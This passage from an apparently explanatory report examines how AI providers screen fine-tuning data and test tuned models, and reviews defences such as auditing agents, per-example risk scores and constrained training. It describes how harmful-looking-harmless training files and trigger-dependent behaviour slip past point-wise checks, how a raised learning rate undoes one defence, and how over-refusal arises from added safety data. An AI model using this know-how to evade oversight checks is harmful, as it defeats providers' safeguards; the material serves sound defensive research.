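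Customers can't change the severity level at which a job fails. Some have permission to loosen the filters on a model in use, but this doesn't affect the screening of fine-tuning data. Ayala (2025) described the problem in *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI*, a post on Microsoft's support forum ("RAI" stands for responsible AI). Ayala's organisation had approval to modify its content filters, but its training job still failed because the data contained violence. The organisation needed those examples to build a classifier. The error message referred to the validation file, which holds the examples a customer sets aside to measure progress, so Microsoft evidently screens that file too.

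Microsoft's documentation is less clear about which models its checks cover today. The safety page lists only GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4. OpenSkillIndex's *Agent-Skills microsoft-foundry-classic*, a third-party index of Microsoft's documentation, places that page under the "classic" version of Foundry, Microsoft's platform for selling AI models. Microsoft's newer page, *Customize a model with fine-tuning*, also lists three versions of GPT-4.1 and four open-weight models, including Llama 3.3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. Neither page makes clear whether the open-weight models go through the same checks.

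Microsoft still seems to screen fine-tuning data. SkillsMP, a site that collects instructions for AI coding tools, carries what appears to be a 2026 Microsoft guide with help for customers whose data has failed a "data safety check". The guide includes a script to check files with Microsoft's own content classifier before submitting them.

OpenAI's screening of training files is visible mainly through its error messages. A customer quoted one rejection message in *Fine-tuning blocked*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum. In it, OpenAI said the file either had too many examples that broke its usage policies or was an attempt to create model outputs that would break them. "Too many" suggests that OpenAI tolerates a few bad examples, which would make sense for companies training on old support conversations. The other reason sounds more like a judgement about the file's purpose. OpenAI didn't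 say which reason applied or how many examples are too many.

The customer had tried to find the offending lines with OpenAI's public moderation tool, which scores text for several kinds of harm. Even with a cut-off of 0.001, which should catch nearly anything suspicious, the tool reportedly flagged nothing. Cohen (2024) reported a similar mismatch in *OpenAI Finetuning failed RAI checks, but moderation API didn't*, after Microsoft's screen rejected a GPT-4o training file for violence.

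Qi and colleagues found the opposite mismatch in their 2023 tests, where OpenAI's service trained on examples that the public tool had flagged. The public tool is therefore a poor predictor of whether a file will pass OpenAI's checks.

It isn't clear when OpenAI's screen runs either. In *`refusals_v3` moderation eval failing on fine-tuning jobs again*, a customer posted the event log of a 2026 job. OpenAI's system validated the training file and queued the job within the same second. The log has no separate entry for a content screen, which could have run during that step or at some other point.

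Google's documented limits concern size and format. Google Cloud accepts up to 10 million text examples for its Gemini 2.5 models, in a file of up to 1 GB. Google doesn't mention any check of what the examples contain, so a customer can't tell from the documentation alone whether it would reject a file of harmful requests with compliant answers.

### Testing the tuned model

After training, OpenAI assesses the tuned model in 13 categories: hate, hate with threats, threatening harassment, violence, sexual content, sexual content involving minors, instructions for self-harm, stated intent to self-harm, illicit acts, propaganda, advice, and two levels of sensitive data. Four of the definitions give almost no detail. For instance, OpenAI defines "advice" only as advice or guidance that violates its policies.

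Each category has its own threshold, and OpenAI blocks the model if too many test examples fail in any category. It doesn't publish the thresholds, the number of examples or the test prompts. There is a good reason to keep the prompts private, because publishing them would make it easier to prepare a model for the test. But the secrecy also prevents outsiders from judging how strict the test is.

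According to its safety page, Microsoft tests the tuned model in a simulated conversation, with the same approach it uses for its base models. If the rate of harmful output is too high, Microsoft blocks the model, tells the customer which categories failed and again charges nothing for the training run. OpenAI doesn't say in its guide whether it charges for a model it blocks.

Microsoft also sells safety evaluations for customers' own applications. According to its transparency note, one GPT-4o model attacks the application to produce a set of test conversations, and another labels the risk in each answer on a scale from very low to high. The test of tuned models may work in much the same way, since it uses Microsoft's built-in risk and safety metrics, but Microsoft doesn't say so explicitly.

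The GPT-4 model that Zhan and colleagues fine-tuned answered some harder requests only after further conversation, so a test with one request and one answer would have counted those as refusals. Microsoft's simulation could detect such cases if it runs for several turns, but neither company publishes the length of its test conversations.

The more important difference is that OpenAI's list includes illicit acts and propaganda, while Microsoft tests only for violence, sexual content, self-harm and hate. In tests by Qi and colleagues, benign fine-tuning weakened refusals most for malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning. None of these clearly belongs to Microsoft's four categories, though the two OpenAI categories should cover at least some of them. The pattern may differ in newer models, but a test limited to Microsoft's categories could miss much of the accidental damage that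 Qi and colleagues measured.

Both tests may also miss models that misbehave on innocent questions, as GPT-4o did after training on insecure code. OpenAI's test appears in customers' error messages as "refusals_v3", a name that suggests it sends harmful requests and checks whether the model declines. The name is weak evidence of how the test works, and OpenAI may run other tests. OpenAI also tells customers to run their own evaluations for their particular use.

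The result of a safety test also depends on whether the model has a safety prompt, and neither OpenAI nor Microsoft publishes the system prompt it uses in its test. Microsoft tells customers to use the same system prompt in training and in use. In experiments by Lyu and colleagues, models treated this way refused fewer harmful requests than models given a safety prompt only after training.

Microsoft also runs safety evaluations when a customer pauses a fine-tuning job, and creates a usable checkpoint only after they are complete. Under its standard roles, an ordinary user in a customer's organisation can fine-tune a model, but only someone with an owner's role can deploy it. This lets a careful company have a second person review the model before deployment, but it doesn't stop a hostile customer, who controls both roles.

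Google's closest equivalent is an optional automatic evaluation that runs after tuning on Google Cloud. The feature is still in preview and available in one region, and customers pay for it separately. Google doesn't describe it as a safety test or say that a poor result would keep a model out of use.

### How an acceptable model can fail

OpenAI's thresholds are secret, but an invented rule shows what can happen with 13 of them. Suppose a provider sends 100 prompts in each category and blocks the model if more than five answers fail. Suppose also that the model has a true failure rate of $p$, meaning the share of answers that would fail if the provider could try every prompt of that kind. The chance that the rule blocks the model in one category is

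$$P = 1 - \sum_{k=0}^{5} \binom{100}{k} p^k (1-p)^{100-k}$$

and the chance that it does so in at least one of 13 independent categories is $1 - (1-P)^{13}$.

A model with a true failure rate of 3% is well within the 5% that the rule allows. But because each test uses only a sample of prompts, there is about an 8% chance that more than five of the model's 100 answers fail. The model has to pass 13 such tests, so the rule blocks it about two times in three.

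| True failure rate in every category | Chance of a block in one category | Chance of a block in at least one of 13 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.05% | 0.7% |
| 2% | 1.5% | 18% |
| 3% | 8% | 67% |
| 5% | 38% | 99.8% |

The 13 results might not be independent. If failures tend to occur in several categories at once, the combined figure would be lower, though never below the 8% for a single category.

A rate of a few percent isn't unusual for an unaltered model. In tests by Qi and colleagues, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate before fine-tuning was between 1.8% and 5.5%. OpenAI's test was different, but if it produced similar rates, the invented rule could block even an unaltered model.

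Raising the limit helps honest customers but weakens the test. If the provider allowed nine failures in 100 instead of five, it would block the 3% model only about 1% of the time. But a model that fails 8% of the prompts in one category and none elsewhere would pass 72% of the time, up from 18% under the old limit.

A larger test avoids most of this trade-off. With 1,000 prompts per category and a limit of 50, the provider would block the 3% model less than 1% of the time and would almost never pass the 8% model. But every job, even one with only ten training examples, would require generating and judging 13,000 answers.

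The false-positive rate, the share of harmless jobs that a check flags, depends on both the size of the test and its limit. Neither OpenAI nor Microsoft publishes this rate in its documentation.

### Datasets that stopped passing

In October 2025, customers complained on OpenAI's developer forum that its checks were rejecting harmless work. They described models that failed the safety test, tests that crashed, and training files that OpenAI's screen blocked. Their posts are unverified, and no one else could examine the datasets.

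The clearest complaint that the result of OpenAI's safety test changed is in *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*. A customer was training GPT-4.1-mini to turn questions about data into steps for an analysis, and the tuned model failed the test. The customer then retrained on an older dataset with the same random seed and settings as before, and the new model failed even though the earlier one had passed.

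One such report could be due to chance, because near-identical runs can produce models with different safety scores. Under the invented rule, a 3% model would pass one test and fail the next about 22% of the time, if the two verdicts are independent. Fixing the seed makes this less likely, but Microsoft warns customers that repeating a job with the same seed and settings can occasionally give a different result.

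Several customers had trouble at around the same time, though, so chance probably doesn't explain all of it. In the thread *Fine-tuning Safety Evaluation Error*, they reported that jobs on GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1-nano were ending with an error in the safety test, in categories such as hate, illicit acts and sexual content. One wrote that the problem hadn't occurred the week before and that the training data had nothing to do with these subjects. The test itself had apparently broken down, so the errors don't show that OpenAI had judged the models unsafe.

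Both threads received the same reply: OpenAI had rolled out an update to prevent the problem from recurring, customers might need to wait a day or two before retrying rejected jobs, and new jobs should work. In the second thread, the reply came from VeitB, whom *Complete and Ongoing History of the OpenAI Developer Community* lists among the forum's moderators, so it was probably a moderator passing on word from OpenAI. When a customer asked for release notes, VeitB had nothing to add. Another customer later reported that the error was still occurring on new jobs and was asked to send the job's details to OpenAI's support address.

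The reply implies an unspecified problem at OpenAI's end. The test might have become too strict by mistake, or a technical fault might have produced failures unrelated to the models. According to IsDown's *Outage in OpenAI* (2025), a third-party copy of OpenAI's public status notice, OpenAI reported delays to supervised fine-tuning jobs on 10 October and had applied a fix by 12 October. The notice doesn't settle which explanation is right, because it contains nothing about wrongly rejected jobs.

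The complaints about blocked training files got no such reply. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a thread dated 17 October 2025 in the OpenAI Developer Community's list, a customer said that OpenAI's service rejected a file for every GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o model but still accepted it for GPT-3.5. OpenAI may screen more strictly for stronger models, which would be reasonable, since a stronger model without refusals can do more harm. The only reply came from another customer, who complained of paying to prepare a dataset and then having it "blocked a month later".

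Other threads from the following weeks have similar subjects. A November thread on the OpenAI Developer Community is about a set of maths problems that OpenAI's service had rejected on safety grounds. Its title shows only that a customer was unhappy, and even many such titles wouldn't give a false-positive rate, because customers whose jobs pass have no reason to post.

The crashes returned in 2026, when the customer who posted the event log had three jobs fail at the last step, on two different base models. Each time, training finished and the service created the tuned model, but the safety test stopped after three attempts because of an internal error. The customer pointed to an earlier run of similar failures in February, which had ended without a public explanation of the cause.

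Failing the job when the test crashes is the safer default, because if a crash let the model through, any fault in the test would also be a security gap. But the customer has then waited for a training run without getting a verdict, and the file may not need fixing. OpenAI's guide explains what to do about a failed category but doesn't cover a test that never finished. The customer who posted the log asked whether the model was usable, so the error message probably hadn't made this clear.

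### Filters on the finished model

Once a fine-tuned model is in use, a filter can still catch harmful requests and answers. A filter that runs separately from the model has an advantage because fine-tuning changes the model's weights but not the filter.

Microsoft applies default filters to every model it sells through Foundry, except audio models. The filters cover the same four kinds of harm as the training checks. They also cover attempts by users to override a model's instructions, and protected material such as copyrighted text. Customers can configure the filters for each deployment, but they cannot change the thresholds a tuned model had to meet before deployment.

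Google Cloud describes its default as the Gemini model plus two filters that customers can't configure, one for child sexual abuse material and one for recitation, meaning the reproduction of copyrighted text. Google recommends this default when customers expect no malicious input.

More filters are available for sexual content, hate, harassment and dangerous content. The customer chooses how likely or severe the harm must be before a filter blocks an answer. Google's safety guide doesn't give the default thresholds. According to the guide, the filters check only the model's responses, and they sometimes block harmless content or miss harmful content. To screen users' prompts as well, a customer can buy a separate service called Model Armor.

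Google's default relies heavily on Gemini's own refusals, which fine-tuning can weaken. If tuning removed them, the two fixed filters would still work, but neither is meant to stop help with fraud, malware or weapons. Any further protection would depend on the other filters, whose thresholds the customer controls. Google doesn't discuss tuned models in that guide, so it may have safeguards for them that it describes elsewhere or hasn't published.

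OpenAI says it also sorts requests to GPT-5 by risk. An organisation that repeatedly sends high-risk requests first gets errors and a warning email. If it continues, usually for more than seven days, OpenAI cuts off its access to the model. OpenAI currently may also restrict or block individual users for suspicious activity in biology or chemistry. It recommends, but does not require, that organisations give each of their users a stable, anonymous identifier, so that it can block one person without blocking the whole organisation.

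It is unclear whether any of this protects fine-tuned models. OpenAI describes the system as applying to GPT-5 requests, but its supervised fine-tuning guide lists only the GPT-4.1 family. OpenAI's ordinary abuse monitoring is separate from this system.

### Strictness, privacy and wrongly blocked jobs

A company's training file may be the most sensitive data it sends to an AI provider. The file can contain medical notes, customers' complaints or legal advice, and the provider has to read it, at least by machine, to check whether it is dangerous.

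Microsoft has done the most to limit what is kept after that reading. It says on its safety page that the evaluations run in a private workspace for each customer, in the same geography as their other resources. Microsoft doesn't store training data for the purpose of the evaluations, and the only result it keeps is whether the model may be deployed, though it tells the customer which categories failed. Microsoft also says that it doesn't share customers' logs or content with the companies that make the models, so OpenAI presumably doesn't see what Microsoft's customers are training its models to do.

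These promises are valuable to a hospital or a bank, but they make mistakes harder to correct. If a check starts rejecting harmless jobs, a record that contains only "deployable" or "not deployable" shows little more than an increase in rejections. If a harmful model passes, an investigator would want to know how narrowly it passed and on which prompts, but under Microsoft's stated policy that information no longer exists.

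OpenAI's service leaves a fuller record, because customers can retrieve the category results from the job's events and OpenAI stores training files until the customer deletes them. This makes a disputed rejection easier to investigate, but it also means OpenAI holds sensitive data for longer. Google keeps the tuned model and a processed copy of the dataset in the region the customer has chosen, although the computing may take place elsewhere in the United States or the European Union.

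Wrongful rejections also affect some customers more than others. A company that builds tools for content moderators, police or crisis counsellors may trigger a screen for violence every time, because its data has to contain the material being screened for, while a firm that trains a model on delivery questions will rarely trigger it. Lowering the severity level for everyone would affect the first group most. Letting them apply for a human review would be fairer, but a person would have to read data that the customer may have promised to keep private.

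A provider could make some improvements without choosing between security and privacy. It could refund blocked jobs, as Microsoft in effect does. It could tell customers whether a model failed the test or the test crashed. It could also publish false-positive rates measured on its own harmless datasets, which would show customers how often to expect a wrongful block without revealing any test prompts.

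Making the existing checks stricter would not be enough on its own. *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* calls these checks "point-wise" because each judges a single training example, test answer or user message. *Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs*, a UK AI Security Institute study by Davies, Winsor and colleagues, found such screening insufficient to prevent misuse of fine-tuning services. Stricter thresholds would therefore block more honest customers and still miss some misuse. The alternative is to audit each fine-tuning job as a whole, but the auditor would then need access to both the training data and the tuned model, which would expose more of what the customer would prefer to keep private.

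## Auditing jobs and constraining training

OpenAI and Microsoft document separate checks of the training file and the tuned model, but a job can pass both and still produce a harmful model. Some researchers have tried to catch such jobs by auditing the whole job, using the file's contents to decide what to ask the model. Others leave the file alone and change the training so that it weakens the model's refusals less.

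### An auditor that sees the whole job

Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, built an auditor from Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet 4 without further training. The auditor receives the training file, the original model and the tuned model, investigates for around 20 turns, and then gives a risk score from 0 to 10. The provider picks a threshold and treats any job that scores at or above it as suspect.

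The auditor can open single lines of the file or have a cheaper model summarise all of it, so that a few bad lines in a long file don't go unread. It can also compare the original and fine-tuned models' answers to the same question. It can run the 330 harmful requests from the 2023 tests by Qi and colleagues, either unchanged or adapted to something it noticed in the file. Adapting them helps because some tuned models refuse ordinary test requests and misbehave only under conditions introduced by their training data.

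The researchers fine-tuned 13 models on OpenAI's service, starting from GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. With eight of them, they reproduced attacks from earlier research, using training files whose examples looked harmless individually. OpenAI's public moderation tool flagged nothing in most of those files. They trained the other five models on benign data: Alpaca, a second collection of helpful answers, questions about proteins, text in Kashmiri, and the educational version of the insecure-code dataset. The auditor examined each model 20 times, for 260 audits in total.

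With every tool and a threshold of 9, it flagged 90 of the 160 audits of harmful models (56.2%) and one of the 100 audits of benign ones. It caught each of the eight attacks at least once, though some much more often than others. With fewer tools it usually caught less:

| What the auditor could use | Harmful jobs caught at a 1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|
| Questions to both models | 1.4% |
| Standard test of harmful requests | 19.4% |
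| Training file | 23.1% |
| Training file and questions | 20.3% |
| Training file, questions and adapted test | 47.7% |
| All tools | 56.2% |

Of the methods in the table, the standard test is the most similar to the safety tests that providers now run on tuned models, and it caught about a fifth of the harmful jobs. Detection improved most when the auditor could use what it had read in the file to choose what to ask the model.

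The 1% false-positive rate is uncertain because it reflects one false alarm in 100 benign audits. The 95% confidence interval runs from almost zero to about 5%, and that assumes 100 separate benign jobs, when there were only five. If the provider allows no false alarms, the auditor with every tool catches 6.2% of harmful jobs, while the one with the file, questions and adapted test still catches 45.3%. Which set of tools looks best therefore depends on a single benign audit. The researchers also set the threshold on the same audits they scored. A provider has to set it in advance and would probably do somewhat worse.

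In some of the false alarms, the auditor had noticed a real problem, because benign fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals. The model trained on Kashmiri, for example, occasionally answered harmful requests, though not very coherently. Whether such an alarm is false depends on whether the provider is trying to detect malicious intent or weakened refusals.

Repeating the audit helped. In one version, ten auditors with access to the file and both models each wrote an assessment, and a lead auditor read these and investigated further. This caught 49.4% of harmful jobs with no false alarms, compared with 5.6% for a single auditor with the same tools. OpenAI's o3 did slightly worse as an auditor than Sonnet 4, and the team couldn't use Anthropic's stronger Opus 4 because its safeguards made it refuse some of the material that an auditor has to read. Newer models may well make better auditors,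 but Egler and colleagues say the method needs more work before a provider could rely on it.

### One hundred malicious jobs in 100,000

Suppose that a provider runs 100,000 fine-tuning jobs and that 100 of them are malicious. Both numbers are invented. At the measured rates, the auditor would produce these results:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious jobs | 56 | 44 | 100 |
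| Harmless jobs | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| All jobs | 1,055 | 98,945 | 100,000 |

Only about one alarm in 19 is right, even though the auditor clears 99% of harmless jobs, because there are so many more harmless jobs to be wrong about. If $m$ is the share of malicious jobs, $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the false-positive rate, the chance that an alarm is right is

$$P(\text{malicious} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{m\,d}{m\,d + (1-m)\,f}$$

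With $m = 0.001$, $d = 0.562$ and $f = 0.01$, 5.3% of alarms would be correct. This result depends heavily on the false-positive rate, $f$, which is the least certain number in the study. A rate of 0.1% would produce 100 false alarms, and 36% of all alarms would be correct. A rate of 5% would produce 4,995 false alarms, and about 1% of all alarms would be correct.

A provider that blocked every flagged job would therefore turn away 999 honest customers to stop 56 malicious ones. It makes more sense to review flagged jobs further. If a person spent an hour on each, the 1,055 jobs would take about six months of full-time work, which a large company could afford.

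A second audit of the flagged jobs would be cheaper. If its mistakes were independent of the first audit's, it would leave about ten false alarms and 32 correct detections. But they probably wouldn't be independent. The auditor tended to give the protein model high scores because it mistook the training data for false medical information, and it could easily do so again.

An audit with only the file and questions cost about $1, which is less than 1% of the $120 that the jobs in the study cost on average to train. Audits with more tools cost more. Auditing is more expensive relative to training when jobs are small, since the ten-example job that Qi and colleagues ran cost less than 20 cents. But providers can't simply skip the audit for small jobs, because they can be just as dangerous.

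The 44 missed jobs are harder to deal with because a customer who wants a harmful model needs only one to pass. A provider would still need to monitor how people use the models that pass.

### Scoring each training example

An audit gives one verdict on a whole job, but a company that uploads a damaging file in good faith would want to know which examples to remove. In *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose "sample-level quantification of safety degradation" (SQSD), a score for each training example. They designed it for benign data, which contains little that a content screen would flag.

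The score uses two directions in a model's weight space, one for danger and one for safety. To get the danger direction, the team trained a copy of the model on harmful answers and subtracted the original weights from the new ones. They got the safety direction the same way, using a copy trained to prefer safe answers.

The researchers then fine-tuned three open-weight models on Dolly and Alpaca and tracked the weights. In every case, the weights drifted steadily along the danger direction and hardly moved along the safety direction. For Qwen3-8B, much of the drift came early, while a reward model's rating of the model's safety fell only from about 5 to 4. The rating then fell to below 1 as the drift slowed. Apparently, the model could drift a certain amount before its refusals weakened.

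To score an example $z$, the method works out how a single gradient step on it would change each of the model's weight matrices. It scales each change to a length of 1, which gives $u_m(z)$ for matrix $m$, and compares it with the danger direction $v_m$ and the safety direction $s_m$, also of length 1:

$$\text{SQSD}(z) = \sum_m \Big( \langle u_m(z), v_m \rangle - \langle u_m(z), s_m \rangle \Big)$$

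Each inner product is 1 when the two directions are the same, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are opposite. An example whose inner product is 0.3 with the danger direction and 0.1 with the safety direction adds 0.2 to the sum for that matrix. Without the scaling, examples with short answers tend to get high scores whether or not they do more harm.

As a test, the team ranked the examples in each dataset, took five groups of 1,000 from the riskiest to the safest, and trained a separate model on each group. These are the shares of harmful test questions that drew an unsafe answer after training on groups from Dolly:

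| Model | Riskiest group | Second | Third | Fourth | Safest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 71.3% | 29.5% | 10.2% | 7.3% | 2.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.8% | 57.3% | 37.5% | 5.3% | 4.7% |
| Llama 2 7B | 45.3% | 14.7% | 5.5% | 2.6% | 0.4% |

The groups are the same size and come from the same public dataset, so the choice of examples made a large difference. In 10 of 12 comparisons across models, datasets and two versions of the danger direction, harm fell at every step from the riskiest group to the safest. The rates are high partly because the researchers trained for ten epochs at a learning rate chosen to make the damage visible.

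A simpler approach, using a reward model to rate the safety of each example, did almost as well at the extremes. The average gap between the riskiest and safest groups was 43.8 percentage points, compared with 49.9 for SQSD. With the reward model's ranking, harm fell at every step in only one of six cases. Still, the gap suggests that a good enough judge can detect some of the risk in "benign" data from the text alone.

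SQSD needs access to a model's weights, which a provider has. It may not need the weights of the model the customer is tuning, because scores computed on Qwen3-8B also ranked the groups correctly for versions with 14 and 32 billion parameters. A provider could perhaps do the scoring on a small model.

But a provider could not screen files with the ranking alone, because even a harmless file has a riskiest fifth. The provider would also have to choose a cut-off and measure how often it flagged harmless examples. The researchers acknowledge that someone could use the same scores to pick out the most damaging data.

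### What a safety term costs

A provider can also accept the whole file and change what the training tries to achieve. Most methods of this kind add a safety term to the ordinary training loss:

$$\min_\theta \; L_{\text{task}}(\theta) + \lambda \, R_{\text{safety}}(\theta)$$

$L_{\text{task}}$ is the loss on the customer's examples, and $R_{\text{safety}}$ is a penalty that grows as the model becomes less safe. $\lambda$ sets how much the penalty counts, and a value of zero gives ordinary fine-tuning.

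Raising $\lambda$ can reduce task performance. Suppose a model has a single weight $w$, with a task loss of $(w-1)^2$, which is lowest at 1, and a safety penalty of $w^2$, which is lowest at 0. The combined loss $(w-1)^2 + \lambda w^2$ is lowest at $w = 1/(1+\lambda)$, which moves further from 1 as $\lambda$ grows.

| $\lambda$ | $w$ | Task loss | Safety penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
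| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| 9 | 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.01 |

Raising the coefficient on the safety term from 0 to 1 removes three quarters of the safety penalty and raises task loss moderately. Raising it from 4 to 9 increases task loss by 0.17 and reduces the safety penalty by only 0.03. The tradeoff is this poor because both goals compete for the same model weight. In a real model, the task and the refusals may depend on partly different weights, so a safety term might raise task loss very little.

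The oldest safety term is the loss on some extra safety examples. *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023) found that adding 3% of such examples, a few hundred in all, made models much safer. If safety examples make up 3% of a file and every example counts equally, this is the same as setting $\lambda$ to about 0.03. A provider could add them without reading the customer's data. But *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) notes that the resulting models also refused too many harmless requests.

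### Giving harmful examples less weight

Antibody, Nguyen and colleagues' method for fine-tuning services, acts both before and during the customer's job. Before the job, the provider trains the model so that a small step towards harmful answers barely lowers the loss on them. Harmful examples in a customer's file then produce small gradients.

During the job, the method gives every example in a batch its own weight. It compares how likely the model thinks the customer's answer $y_i$ is with how likely it thinks a standard refusal is:

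$$r_i = \log \frac{p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)}{p_\theta(\text{refusal} \mid x_i)}, \qquad w_i = \frac{e^{r_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{r_j/\tau}}$$

A model with its refusals intact is likely to refuse a harmful request, so the harmful example gets a low $r_i$ and a small weight. The constant $\tau$ controls how much the weights differ. In a batch of two with scores of 2 and −2, the weights are 0.98 and 0.02 if $\tau$ is 1, and 0.73 and 0.27 if $\tau$ is 4. Nobody has to label the data, because the weights come from the model's own tendency to refuse.

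This works only while the model still refuses. If harmful examples weaken its refusals, those examples receive more weight and the damage speeds up. Nguyen and colleagues therefore add one more term before the job, which trains the model to keep refusing after a simulated harmful step.

They tested the method on Llama 2 7B with 800 GSM8K maths problems and 200 harmful examples. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model gave harmful answers to 23.9% of 699 test requests. The training beforehand cut this to 13.0%, adding the weights cut it to 4.4%, and adding the refusal term cut it to 1.2%. Maths accuracy rose from 10.9% with ordinary fine-tuning to 16.0% with the training beforehand, fell to 13.8% with the weights, and recovered to 15.1% with the refusal term.

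Antibody did less well on AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, where harmful answers fell from 39.5% to 24.2% and the task score fell from 61.4% to 58.1%. Lisa, an older method that alternates between the customer's data and safety examples, cut harmful answers to 11.4% with almost the same task score. The AlpacaEval jobs ran for 100 epochs instead of 20, and only once each, so it isn't clear whether the long training or the kind of data caused Antibody's weaker result. Providers should worry about this result most, because many customers' files look more like general instructions than like maths problems.

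The tests covered files with up to 25% harmful examples. The weights in a batch always add up to one, so the method needs benign examples to weight more heavily. It isn't meant for files that are entirely harmful, which data screening is better suited to stop. The weighting might also hurt honest customers with sensitive data. For example, if a company is training a tool for content moderators, the model might learn least from the examples that a cautious model would tend to refuse.

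### A penalty on attention

*Surgery* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a method of the same name that works only during the customer's fine-tuning job. It acts on attention heads, the parts of a language model that determine how much each token draws on earlier ones. Many heads put a large share of their attention on one token, often the first, regardless of its content. Researchers call that token an attention sink.

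For each head $h$, the team measured how much attention goes to the sink when the model processes harmful answers and subtracted the amount for refusals. The difference, $d_h$, was positive for about half of the heads and negative for the rest. Surgery penalises the positive ones:

$$R_{\text{safety}} = \frac{1}{|H|} \sum_{h \in H} \max(0, d_h)$$

where $H$ is the set of all heads. The provider needs its own small collections of harmful answers and refusals to compute this at each step, but it doesn't need to know which of the customer's examples are harmful.

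The paper's reason for picking this quantity is not very convincing. When the share of harmful data increased from none to half in models trained with Lisa, the number of heads with a positive difference rose only from 553 to 580, out of 1,024 in a Llama model of that size. The paper also contradicts itself about whether switching those heads off makes a model more or less harmful. The penalty could still work for some other reason, and the results suggest that it does.

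Liu and colleagues used GSM8K problems with 10% harmful examples and tried several values of $\lambda$ on two models:

| $\lambda$ | Llama 3 8B harmful answers | Llama 3 8B maths score | Qwen 2.5 14B harmful answers | Qwen 2.5 14B maths score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary fine-tuning) | 27.6% | 64.7% | 27.3% | 90.7% |
| 0.1 | 25.0% | 67.4% | 24.5% | 90.2% |
| 10 | 10.7% | 68.1% | 17.5% | 90.4% |
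| 100 | 9.0% | 68.5% | 12.8% | 90.5% |
| 300 | 8.9% | 68.5% | 11.3% | 90.8% |
| 500 | 8.4% | 68.4% | 22.2% | 86.7% |

With a penalty of up to 300, the safety term did not measurably reduce accuracy, unlike in the one-weight model. At 500, Llama still showed no problems, but Qwen lost four points of accuracy and became twice as harmful as at 300. Too large a penalty can apparently disrupt training instead of making the model safer, and the threshold differs between models. A provider would have to find a suitable value for each base model it offers.

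The penalty's effects also depend on the learning rate. At a tenth of the usual rate, harmful answers fell to 1.5%, but the maths score was only 19.4%, compared with 47.7% for ordinary fine-tuning at that rate, because the model was learning the task slowly and the penalty outweighed that learning. At ten times the usual rate, 23.3% of answers were harmful and the maths score fell to 6.2%. A customer who can choose the learning rate can therefore undo much of the penalty's benefit.

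Surgery and Antibody haven't faced each other in a common test, but both teams compared their method with ordinary fine-tuning and with Lisa on GSM8K:

| Method | Llama 2 7B, 20% harmful data: harmful answers | Llama 2 7B: maths score | Llama 3 8B, 10% harmful data: harmful answers | Llama 3 8B: maths score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 23.9% | 10.9% | 27.6% | 64.7% |
| Lisa | 5.9% | 9.2% | 14.8% | 69.5% |
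| Antibody | 1.2% | 15.1% | not tested | not tested |
| Surgery | not tested | not tested | 8.9% | 68.5% |

Both beat Lisa on safety. The two can't be compared with each other using the Llama 2 and Llama 3 columns, because the models, the amount of harmful data and the training settings all differ. Liu and colleagues also tested a method that keeps the opening words of an answer close to the original model's, on the theory that refusals depend mostly on those words. It reduced harmful answers to 17.6%, a smaller improvement than Lisa or Surgery achieved.

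Neither method would slow a service down much. With Surgery, a job that normally took 0.19 hours took 0.24 and used about 5% more memory. Antibody needs preparation only once for each base model, though its weights add some work to every job.

### Repairing the model afterwards

A provider could also let the job run normally and repair the tuned model before releasing it to the customer. Nguyen and colleagues list several ways to do this, such as removing weights linked to harm or merging the tuned model with a safer one.

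Latif and colleagues propose a method called ESPG that uses only 30 training prompts and no gradients. In each round, it makes 30 copies of the model with small random changes to the weights, and a judge scores their answers. It then moves the model towards the changes that scored well:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \alpha \, \hat{g}_t - \alpha \lambda \, (\theta_t - \theta_{\text{start}})$$

Here $\hat{g}_t$ is the direction indicated by the scores and $\alpha$ is the step size. The last term pulls the model back towards its starting weights so that it doesn't lose what it has learnt. Raising this $\lambda$ protects the task but weakens the repair, which is the opposite of what raising $\lambda$ does in constrained training.

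On harmful requests, the final answer counts for three quarters of the judge's score and the visible reasoning for one quarter, because a model can reason through a harmful plan and then refuse. On harmless requests, the score depends on helpfulness, so a model that refused everything would get nothing for them. This discourages the excessive refusals that came with extra safety examples.

Lyu and colleagues added a safety prompt only after training, whereas Latif and colleagues used one during the repair so that the model would produce more safe answers to learn from. They then removed it because they couldn't count on users to include it.

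The evidence comes from one case, VibeThinker-3B, a small open-weight model trained for reasoning. ESPG made it less likely to give unsafe answers and kept most of its maths ability. But Claude Opus 4.8 served as judge in both the repair and the evaluation, so some of the gain could come from fitting the model to that judge's scoring. Latif and colleagues leave open whether an independent judge would find the same improvement. They also repaired a published reasoning model, and results could differ for a customer's fine-tuning job.

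Repair may not fully fix a model, since those that Dubiński and colleagues repaired still misbehaved on some prompts. A provider would also have to repeat the repair after every job, because customers can sometimes fine-tune an already tuned model, as OpenAI has allowed.

### All 72 runs became more harmful

Most of these methods have encouraging results from their inventors. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, checked how well such results last when an attacker keeps training. They surveyed 15 defences, including Antibody's preparation stage, and tested six, all of which change a model before release. Some try to stop the model from learning harmful answers, and others try to make it useless if it learns them.

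The researchers applied each of the six defences to four open-weight models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. They then trained every defended model on 9,000 harmful examples for three epochs at each of three learning rates, for a total of 72 runs. A judge scored the models' answers to 1,000 other harmful requests on a scale from 0 to 1, based on how useful the answers were for the harmful purpose.

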